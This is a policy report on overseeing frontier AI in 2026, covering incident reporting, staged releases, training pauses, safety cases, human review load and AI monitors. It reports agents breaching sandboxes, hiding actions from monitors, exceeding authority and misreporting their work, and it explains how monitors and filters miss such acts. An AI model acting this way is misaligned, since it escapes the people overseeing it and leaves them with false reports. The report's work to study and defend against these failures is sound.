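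A third counts attempts by AI systems to subvert real research, for example by sabotaging an experiment or hiding misbehaviour. The count is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the company's monitors miss. The same paper proposes testing the monitors by instructing a model to subvert the work and seeing how often they notice. If they catch 80% of the staged attempts, 12 detected real incidents suggest a total of about 15. If they catch only 20%, the same 12 suggest about 60. Real attempts may be easier or harder to catch than staged ones, so either total is a rough estimate.

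The researchers suggest that governments collect some of these figures confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. Their main candidates are subversion incidents, capital share, the distribution of computing power and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions. Totals would protect commercial secrets, but they could hide one company's poor oversight if several others had good oversight. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report any of these metrics, though they could include them in their quarterly summaries.

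### What reporting costs

A candid report helps investigators because it sets out what failed, which safeguards fell short and what engineers knew at the time. Hoefer warns that it would be just as useful to someone suing or prosecuting the company. Lawyers may therefore advise staff to write less, or to wait until they are certain. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, which give companies some legal protection if they report early and honestly. If that protection were too broad, people harmed by an incident could lose the evidence they need in court.

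Reports can also help attackers. On 6 July OpenAI told another company about a flaw its agents had found in that company's software. A detailed report to the government that week would have described the flaw, possibly before the company had time to fix it. Filing a short report first and the technical details later would reduce this risk. SB 53 allows amended reports, and the federal bill would require developers to add information as it became available.

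If a rule requires a report of every near miss, officials may overlook important reports among trivial ones. Suppose a company's agents run 500,000 sessions a day and a control blocks something in one of every 10,000. That company alone would file 50 reports a day. Monthly totals would be enough for most of these, with full reports when a control failed or several agents cooperated. But a threshold can also be so high that officials learn almost nothing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that none of the frontier companies had met SB 53's thresholds when it passed.

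The most serious problem may be that reporting rules reward companies for not looking for incidents. A company that searches its logs every day will find and report more incidents than a rival that rarely checks, and so seem less safe, which makes a low count weak evidence of safety. In September, after several voluntary disclosures by OpenAI, Reuters linked the company to an undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. Regulators could partly correct the incentive by requiring developers to keep logs and by testing whether the developers' monitors catch planted violations.

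### The comparison with aviation

Aviation offers a model for protected reporting. In the United States, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report mistakes and close calls to the space agency NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which enforces the rules, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI equivalent could let engineers report a near miss to a body with no power to fine their employer.

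Removing names from incident reports would protect people less in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so a report about a confusing runway sign need not identify anyone. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a description of an unusual experiment could identify the company and perhaps the team. Pilots also usually notice a close call as it happens, but a developer may learn what its agents did only weeks later, by searching millions of records.

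A plane crash is hard to hide, and the National Transportation Safety Board can investigate it without the airline's permission. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, OpenAI chose the reviewers and negotiated what they could examine. Protected reports from staff would be a useful source of information about near misses in AI, but serious incidents would still need an investigator whose access doesn't depend on the developer.

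Lessons also last longer in aviation than in AI. An aircraft type may fly for decades, and a fix developed for one aircraft can prevent the same fault in hundreds of others. A developer may replace an AI model within months, and the next one may fail differently. Reports on weak controls, such as credentials that many agents share or alerts that nobody follows up, are therefore likely to stay useful longer than reports on one model's quirks.

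## Does releasing a model in stages buy time to understand it?

Staged deployment is meant to expose a model's problems while only a few people are using it. Before admitting the first group, the developer should decide what it wants to find out, what result would justify admitting more people, and how it would withdraw the model. Suppose a company lets 50 firms use a new coding agent for a month to learn how often the agent exceeds its instructions. The company decides in advance to open the agent to everyone if this happens in fewer than one session in 10,000, because without a set threshold it could call almost any result good enough. It runs the agent on its own servers so that it can switch the agent off.

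A delay also gives other people time to prepare, for example by fixing software that the model could attack. In 2026, developers used most of the time they gained to make such fixes and to strengthen their own security. They learned less about why their models behave as they do.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI published the smallest version of its language model GPT-2 and withheld the largest, because it feared people would use that version to mass-produce disinformation and spam. It released a larger version in May, another in August and the full model in November. Anyone could download and keep the published weights, so OpenAI could not admit a few users and later remove them, and it staged the release by size instead.

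By November, a survey by researchers at Cornell University had found that people gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest. OpenAI said the small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. It had also found no strong evidence of misuse. Waiting had also become less useful, because two graduate students had published their own version of the full model in August.

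In 2022, OpenAI wrote that the misuse it had seen in practice, such as spam for dubious medical products, often differed from what it had feared. In 2025, it described its early approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution". During the nine months of staged release, OpenAI had answered the questions it set out to answer, but those questions did not cover much of the misuse of its later models.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

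In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. Companies including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft joined Project Glasswing, an effort to patch flaws that the model had found in widely used software. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball notes that some people doubted the model was so dangerous, but he takes the companies' participation as a sign that they believed it was.

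Patching is a good use of a delay. A bank that repairs a flaw is safer against all attackers, whichever model they use. But patching teaches the bank little about when Mythos would ignore instructions. Anthropic's evidence that the model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it came from examining the model's internals, which ordinary access to a hosted model doesn't allow.

Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House, also thinks Mythos is about as capable as one would expect from its size and computing power. If he is right, rivals with similar resources could soon build something comparable, and the software companies had only a short time to finish their repairs.

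### Government access before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It directs national security agencies to set up classified tests that determine which systems are "covered frontier models", according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out a licensing scheme (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

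An earlier draft included a request for up to 90 days. Arnold & Porter (2026) reports that the administration withdrew the draft on 21 May, after the president reportedly objected that it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese ones.

Law firms describe the 30 days differently. WilmerHale describes them as access before public release, while Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* specifies access before release to "other trusted partners". Both can be right if the government gets the model first, then the partners, then the public. The 30 days would then limit the government's head start over the partners, but not how long the public waits.

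*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes two cases from June and July, before any framework was ready. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 through a two-week gated rollout, and the government shut down Anthropic's frontier models, including Claude Fable 5, for 19 days. De Mooy writes that the review process had no legal basis beyond government pressure, but she attributes the shutdown to an export control order, which a company has to obey. Both can be true because the executive order gave the government no power to take a model off the market, and officials had to use separate export powers against Anthropic. OpenAI's rollout depended on the company's cooperation, however reluctant.

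The public learned little from either case. It doesn't know what officials learned about GPT-5.6 in those two weeks, or whether the rollout changed anything except the release date. The shutdown showed that a government can withdraw a hosted model from all its users. Customers had no warning, and the government had not published its reasons for such a step or a way to get the model reinstated.

The framework was due by 1 August, and the White House then said the document would stay secret. The administration had also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that assesses models, to stop publishing its results. De Mooy accepts that officials should examine models with advanced hacking abilities and that some technical details must stay classified. But she points out that the thresholds in export rules, such as the length of encryption keys, have long been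 public, while the government has kept its assessment methods secret.

She wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, and to report each year how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. A model would be released when the time for review ran out unless officials named a law that allowed them to restrict it and explained why.

Secrecy has a purpose, since a developer who knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them. But that doesn't justify withholding the number of reviews or their outcomes. Without those facts, a company could advertise that its model had completed the government's review, and a hospital considering the model would not know what the review had checked. Ball prefers private bodies that inspect developers and verify their safety claims. These bodies could tell customers more if they were free to publish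 their findings.

### GPT-6 Astra's limited rollout

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached its published "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if, without a person guiding each step, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems or carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

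Further testing settled the question. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have met the material in training. It built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had known about. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model was Critical. (Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* gives 3 September, which was the launch date.)

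OpenAI also tested its safeguards during the delay. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, while Sol refused 59%. In tests based on the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach, Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

Because of these results, a small group of testers got the advanced cyber abilities first, while everyone else got a version with more refusals and with monitors that can stop a task. Of the 2026 cases, this one came closest to how staging is supposed to work. But most of what OpenAI learned was about Astra's abilities and safeguards. The model still launched with reasoning that was harder to monitor than Sol's, and Apollo Research had only three days to test it.

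Later that month, AISI reported that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulated software supply chain. OpenAI's trap tests had suggested the opposite, so a model that behaves well in one set of tests can still break the rules in another. It is also unclear how much time OpenAI gained, because it had not announced a release date to compare with the actual one.

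### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but decided against it after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes gave a false account of what it had done and tended to exceed its authority without checking with the user. It had also improved in that it was less likely to give up on a difficult task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

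The two changes may be related, since an agent trained to overcome obstacles might treat a missing permission as another one. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model, which explains why some headlines described a pause and others a cancellation.

This decision is stronger evidence than the one on GPT-6 Astra that release gates can work, because OpenAI gave up a planned product. It also gave researchers a specific fault to study. But OpenAI published no figure for the standard the model missed, so outsiders can't tell by how much it failed or by how much Astra had passed.

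### Pauses in training

A developer can also stop earlier, before a model is finished, as OpenAI did several times in 2026. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release, but Fortune (2026) notes that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. The table includes the GPT-6.1 decision for comparison.

| What OpenAI held back | Condition for going ahead | What happened next |
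|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Safer research environments and wider monitoring; no figure | Resumed after two weeks |
| Its largest planned training run | New safety and security requirements; no figure | Restarted on 28 August |
| Astra work that fell short of the security rules of 7 August | Each task had to meet the rules | Some resumed; much was still paused on 18 August |
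| Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, from September | Additional safeguards; no figure | Training resumed on 1 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | An internal standard for staying within scope and reporting honestly; no figure | Still held back on 18 November |

The September pause followed a training run in which an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network controls. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to 2 September, and Mint dates it to 20 September. Mint's date is almost certainly right because it comes from OpenAI's report of 25 September. NDTV may have dropped the zero from "20".

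OpenAI used that pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its sandboxes. The agents found several unknown flaws, as well as one in Brotli, a data compression tool used across the web. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that frontier training now runs without internet access. It also reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a separate review earlier in the year, found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified this.

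These measures make an escape less likely, but they don't explain why the agents kept looking for a way out. Explaining that requires studying the model and its training. After the summer, OpenAI applied its alignment techniques to more stages of training, but it has published more about the new barriers than about what it learned from that work.

Axios reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control it. Later that year, after OpenAI cited its own pause as an example of a costly safety decision, Anthropic said it was delaying the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and had decided to do so independently of any security incident. It did not state any condition that had to be met before training could start.

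### Safety cases before training

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries used safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied them to development as well as deployment and focused mainly on their use inside the company. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

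Suppose a developer claims that a run can't do serious harm outside its sandbox. Its evidence is that the training computers have no internet connection and that a team of agents tried to escape for a week and failed. If someone then finds a new flaw in the sandbox, the failed escapes no longer support the claim. OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause every affected run at once when this happens.

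The guidelines are also meant to stop a team from approving its own argument too easily. A colleague looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can veto the run, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

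That last rule might not have helped in September. By Mint's account, a person began reviewing the alert within three minutes, yet the run continued for about two and a half hours. A rule from August fits the case better. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Either the September alert ranked below top priority, or the staff took longer than the rule allows.

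Everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to train the model. The guidelines give auditors access to check the argument, but they don't set an acceptable level of risk. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they also apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of the model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody can fully anticipate. A case written before training describes a model that doesn't exist yet, so the developer would need to revise it during training.

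Readable reasoning could become a condition for training too. At Astra's launch, Pachocki repeated OpenAI's promise to limit losses of monitorability and added that the company would "withhold scaling" until it regained confidence, according to TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra*. He gave no figure for the limit either. OpenAI later proposed shared limits on AI and suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as a possible measure of progress. Before its model passed the first limit, a developer would have to meet criteria that focus on monitorability. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer would also still need to know how much monitorability is enough.

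So far, only OpenAI's cyber gate has a detailed public definition, and crossing it requires stronger safeguards, not a halt. The other gates depend on the company's judgement at the time.

### What a delay costs

A model that brings in $10 billion a year earns about $27 million a day, so a 19-day shutdown could cost its developer $520 million. The loss would be smaller if some customers waited or switched to the company's older models. The cost of a delayed launch is harder to estimate because nobody knows how many customers the model would have attracted. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to research, but published no total. It estimates that the extra monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

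Users also lose out. A scientist who could have used the model in August may have to wait until October, even though most users would never have triggered the failure that worries the developer. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to disrupt more work at launch than it ultimately intends, including work unrelated to security. In ChatGPT and Codex, users can review a paused task and continue, but when software uses the model through the API, the task stops.

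Defenders have a particular reason to object to limits on a model's hacking abilities, because they need the same skills as attackers. Suppose a hospital's security engineers could check 50 systems a month with the full version of a model but only five without it. If criminals get a similar tool while the hospital is still waiting, the delay has made the hospital less safe. OpenAI addresses this by widening access for defensive work in steps, through its Daybreak Blue programme. This is reasonable, provided the early places go to organisations that many people depend on and not only to those with the best connections.

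Early access can also be a commercial advantage. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* warns companies that the criteria for becoming a trusted partner are still undefined and could affect competition. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations with early access and finds no published rules for joining them. She calls this industrial policy without accountability and expects smaller firms, researchers and civil society groups to be shut out. Publishing the criteria and reserving places for independent researchers would reduce the unfairness. The early stage would also reveal more about the model, because independent researchers have more reason to look for its faults than partners hoping to build products on it.

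### What a small first group misses

If a model does something dangerous once in every 100,000 sessions and 100 organisations each run 200 sessions, there is only about an 18% chance that any of them sees it (1 − 0.99999²⁰⁰⁰⁰). After general release, with ten million sessions a day, it would happen about 100 times a day.

If testers see no failures in n independent sessions during the first stage, they can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. For 20,000 sessions, that limit is about one in 6,700. But it applies to later users only if they resemble the first ones. Security engineers at large companies give a model different tasks from teenagers or fraudsters, and they are more likely to notice when something goes wrong. Widening access gradually helps because each stage adds sessions and new kinds of user while the developer can still reverse the release.

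### Risk before anyone outside has access

Staging a public release does nothing about harm that a model causes during training, testing or internal use, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Government access under the executive order may also come only after a company has used the model internally for months.

OpenAI has therefore begun to introduce its models in stages within the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. The company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave. For Astra, it also required an alignment evaluation before wider internal use.

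In an earlier case, OpenAI tested new monitors before redeploying a model built for long tasks. It replayed a small set of internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new monitors caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. This is a direct way to learn from one stage before starting the next, but like the replay of the July breach, it used only known incidents.

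### Open weights

A company that hosts a model can suspend it, as happened with Fable 5. Once it has published the weights, it can delete its own copy but not anyone else's. A developer of open-weight models can still offer hosted access to a few users first, then to everyone, and publish the weights last. Publishing the weights requires the strongest evidence, because a fault found a week later will stay in every copy whose owner doesn't fix it. People can also remove safeguards from their own copies, so tests of the protected version are a poor guide to what those copies will do.

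Open-weight models also limit how much time a closed release can provide. Patricia Titus of the security company Abnormal AI told TechRadar that open-weight models typically trail the most capable models by only months. If a comparable open-weight model appears six months after a closed one, software companies have about six months to fix the flaws it could be used to exploit, however carefully the closed model's developer controls access.

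## Can people still use the information they are given?

Readable reasoning, incident reports and staged releases all produce material that somebody has to read. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs in a week, and in 10 of them an agent does something it shouldn't. A monitor catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Reviewers then get 9 real alerts and about 500 false ones, and one bad run never reaches them. At ten minutes an alert, they need about 85 hours, more than two full-time reviewers work in a week.

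By the standards of the monitorability tests, this is a good monitor, with a g-mean² of about 0.86 (0.9 × 0.95). False alerts still outnumber real ones by more than 50 to one, because the monitor checks far more good runs than bad ones.

| Case | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9 | 500 | 2% | 85 |
| Monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of good runs | 9 | 50 | 15% | 10 |
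| Second monitor checks the alerts, passing on 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false | 8 | 25 | 24% | 6 |
| Bad runs are ten times as common | 90 | 495 | 15% | 98 |

Adding a second monitor cuts the work by more than 90%, but about one more bad run goes undetected. This works well only if the two monitors make different mistakes.

People also overlook things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for target objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If reviewers of 509 alerts also missed 30% of the real ones, they would recognise about 6 of the 9. That figure is only an illustration, because reading an agent's log is a different task from searching a picture.

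The real numbers are more lopsided than the invented ones. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) compiles figures that Anthropic has published. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50. That means people read about one in a million of all transcripts, or fewer. At OpenAI, the monitors escalated between 10 and 100 of every million internal coding sessions. These shares would be acceptable if the filters reliably picked out the right cases, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

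Companies also have a reason to review less. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person, so careful review appears in its figures as idle time. Without the waiting, the same work could in principle finish five times as fast.

### What happened to review at one company

In software companies, a colleague traditionally reads each proposed code change before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. It uses records of 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI. The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times,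 so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes.

The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment, and the share of changes on which a reviewer wrote something fell from about 39% to 21%.

For every 100 changes at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a written comment rose from roughly 39 to 65, so people were not doing less, but the number that no person had reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

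Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss many defects and anything that makes the software harder to maintain. The measures would probably also miss a flaw that an agent had hidden on purpose. The company had also set no limit on spending on AI tools, so its experience may not be typical.

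A survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests that the strain is common. Of 202 developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with code from agents. Although 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Without a record of an approved action, an investigator has little to work with later.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of developers used AI to understand a change or guide their review, but it found no support for the idea that this eliminates the problem of volume. One reason may be that AI-written code takes longer to discuss. An analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code. He and colleagues found no extra rounds,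 but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to approval.

### Explanations can make errors harder to catch

An agent usually submits its code with a written account of what it did and why. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Oxford and SaferAI researchers Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) think this account weakens the review, because the reviewer reads the agent's stated purpose first and then checks that the code fits it, instead of asking what else the code might do. Giving reviewers more time wouldn't solve this, because even a careful reviewer starts from the same account.

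Carlucci and colleagues also describe a problem that develops more slowly. Agents write tests and documentation as well as code, and reviewers later use these to judge what is normal. If the agents have a consistent blind spot, it can end up in the tests that ought to expose it. They worked from public documents and did not watch anyone review code, so they present both problems as possibilities to investigate.

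Experiments on other tasks make the first problem plausible. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Some could see the model's inputs and how it weighted them, while others saw only its answer. People were better at predicting the model's behaviour when it was simple and they could see how it worked. But those who saw the workings were worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

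In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations of an AI's answers helped people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school entrance questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. People working with an AI did better than either alone, but explanations did not improve their results further.

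Other experiments show that an explanation can help when it makes the AI's answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they got an explanation that let them check the suggested route easily. A coding agent could similarly give its reviewer a short test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, since a paragraph saying that the fault is fixed gives the reviewer nothing to check.

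People can also make their own decision before they see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that this and similar designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation, but participants liked the most effective designs least. A company could ask reviewers to write down what a change does before they read the agent's description of it, but with twice as many changes to read, many reviewers would resent the extra step.

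### Skills that weaken with disuse

Someone who relies on AI for ordinary cases may become worse at the cases it gets wrong. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopy. They compared only examinations done without the tool, 795 in the three months before it was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

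That is a fall of about a fifth, but nobody randomly assigned the doctors to work with or without AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the doctors may have been busier in the second. The doctors may also have kept their skill but paid less attention because they had got used to a prompt on the screen. Patients would be no better off, but the remedy would be different.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, reports a randomised trial at Anthropic that tested how using AI affects learning. Fifty-two programmers, mostly junior, had to use a Python library they didn't know, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Those who asked the assistant about concepts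 scored better than those who had it write the code. However, they chose how to use the assistant, so stronger programmers may simply have asked better questions.

A short quiz can't show what happens over a career, but the gap matters for oversight because today's junior staff will later become reviewers. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a study by Balepur and colleagues with a similar result. Coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code, and most of the advantage disappeared when they had to extend the code without the agent.

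In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator without the automation. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. For someone overseeing AI, the comparable skill is judging whether a result makes sense. Diagnosing a real fault from the logs without help would exercise that skill better than occasional typing practice.

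Rotation deals with tiredness more than with lost skill. EU aviation security rules normally limit a screener to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images, then require at least 10 minutes of other work. Screening systems also insert images of fake weapons to keep staff alert and measure how many they find. A company could plant violations among its alerts in the same way. Adding 50 to the 509 alerts would raise the share worth catching from 2% to about 11% and add about eight hours of reading.

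Training can help if it includes failures of the automated system. In a laboratory experiment with 24 people running a simulated industrial process, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some of them to faults in their automated adviser during training. These participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, though the training did not remove the problem completely. I would not put much weight on the size of an effect from so few people.

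### Duties to understand

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand what the systems can and can't do, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

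Judging by the evidence above, the duty covers the right subjects but requires little that anyone could measure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that the Act doesn't specify well how much overseers must understand. Overseers can also know about automation bias and still fail to resist it, but Article 14 doesn't require a test of whether they notice errors. Nor does it require practice without AI or limit how many cases one person may handle.

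Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each accepted 20% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 4% of false matches. The benefit shrinks if both have read the same persuasive explanation.

The comprehension audits paper proposes a stricter check for AI research done by agents. An independent auditor picks an important piece of work, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and questions the people responsible for it. They answer without AI, as a student defends a thesis. Between them, they must know the design thoroughly, including how the code behaves, and be familiar with the main results. They don't have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, because nobody in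 the industry can reliably do that yet.

People who fail an audit must stop developing the work in question, and halt any release that depends on it, until they can show that they understand it. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release models. The paper cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully, so the prospect of an audit might help even when no audit takes place.

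Sample audits are better at finding a general decline than a particular danger. Suppose a company completes 200 such pieces of work in a quarter, nobody understands 20 of them, and auditors examine 20 at random. The auditors have nearly a 90% chance of finding at least one that nobody understands, but only a 10% chance of examining any particular one. Every piece of safety-critical work would therefore need an audit. Staff could also cram for the interview and understand the work only after approving it, which would be better than never understanding it but too late to stop a mistake.

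### AI systems as monitors

People can't read everything, so companies have other AI systems read it first. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four automated layers that run before any human responds. The first is the activation probes, which produce many false alarms, and the second is a model that reviews what they flag. If that model finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the episode and can run code to test the evidence. For sensitive work, a last layer compares the transcript with network logs before alerting anyone. NDTV Profit reports that the most advanced training runs and internal coding traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model.

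This works like the second monitor in the table, repeated several times. To estimate what the probes miss, OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the traffic they clear to the next layer, according to Diario TI's account of the post. If the next layer found 3 bad sessions in that sample, OpenAI would estimate that the probes had missed about 60 in total. That estimate is too low if the next layer misses some as well.

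Even after this filtering, false alarms limit how people can respond. Only alerts from the most advanced training can wake someone at night. People handle other alerts during working hours, and OpenAI has switched off paging for its internal coding traffic.

OpenAI's replay of the July breach suggests that the layers would have given useful warning. But in July the company had no monitors for misaligned behaviour running on the evaluations involved, so the replay only compares the new system with having no such monitors. OpenAI hasn't published detection rates, so outsiders can't work out how many bad runs the system misses.

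Monitors have to judge whole sequences of actions as well as single steps. After problems with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI warned that every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. For example, an agent might ask to read a customer file, then to make a backup, then to upload a backup to a server. A person who sees the three requests on different days might approve each one. A monitor with the full history is more likely to notice that customer data is leaving the company.

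*OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI estimated the extra computing at 20%. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* notes that the share varies a lot between tasks. If monitored work made up a quarter of a company's computing, the extra computing would be about 5% of the total. OpenAI has since revised the system, so the figure may have changed.

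A cheaper monitor may miss more. OpenAI says that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on two other models in the series, Terra and Luna, though it had tuned the instructions for Sol. Relying on one company's models is also risky because they may share blind spots, which could explain why GPT-6.2 Astra did worse in the AISI test after reading GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. Buying a monitor from another developer would reduce that risk but let that developer see confidential work.

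### When one model summarises another

Much of what reaches a person is now a summary. Anthropic's staff review 50 transcripts a week, after AI has filtered and summarised them. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, quoted in the comprehension audits paper, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) suggests showing users a second model's summary of the reasoning, so that developers don't have to train the original reasoning to look presentable.

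A summary is often enough to show someone what an agent was working on and where to look next, but it is much less useful for noticing what the summariser left out. Suppose an agent is locked out of a folder, finds a colleague's password in an old file and uses it. "The agent resolved an access problem and completed the task" would be a true summary, but it would give a busy reviewer no reason to open the log.

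Models also tend to overstate findings when they summarize. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. The odds of overgeneralizing a finding were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. The study covered research papers, not agent logs, but a model summarizing a log could similarly turn "it worked in these tests" into "it works".

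Companies can reduce the harm from inaccurate summaries by linking each sentence to the log lines that support it. Those links help reviewers catch invented claims but not omissions, so somebody also has to read a random sample of the original logs in full. If reviewers read several hundred logs and found nothing important missing from the summaries, they would have some reason to trust the other summaries.

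### Results that nobody could have produced

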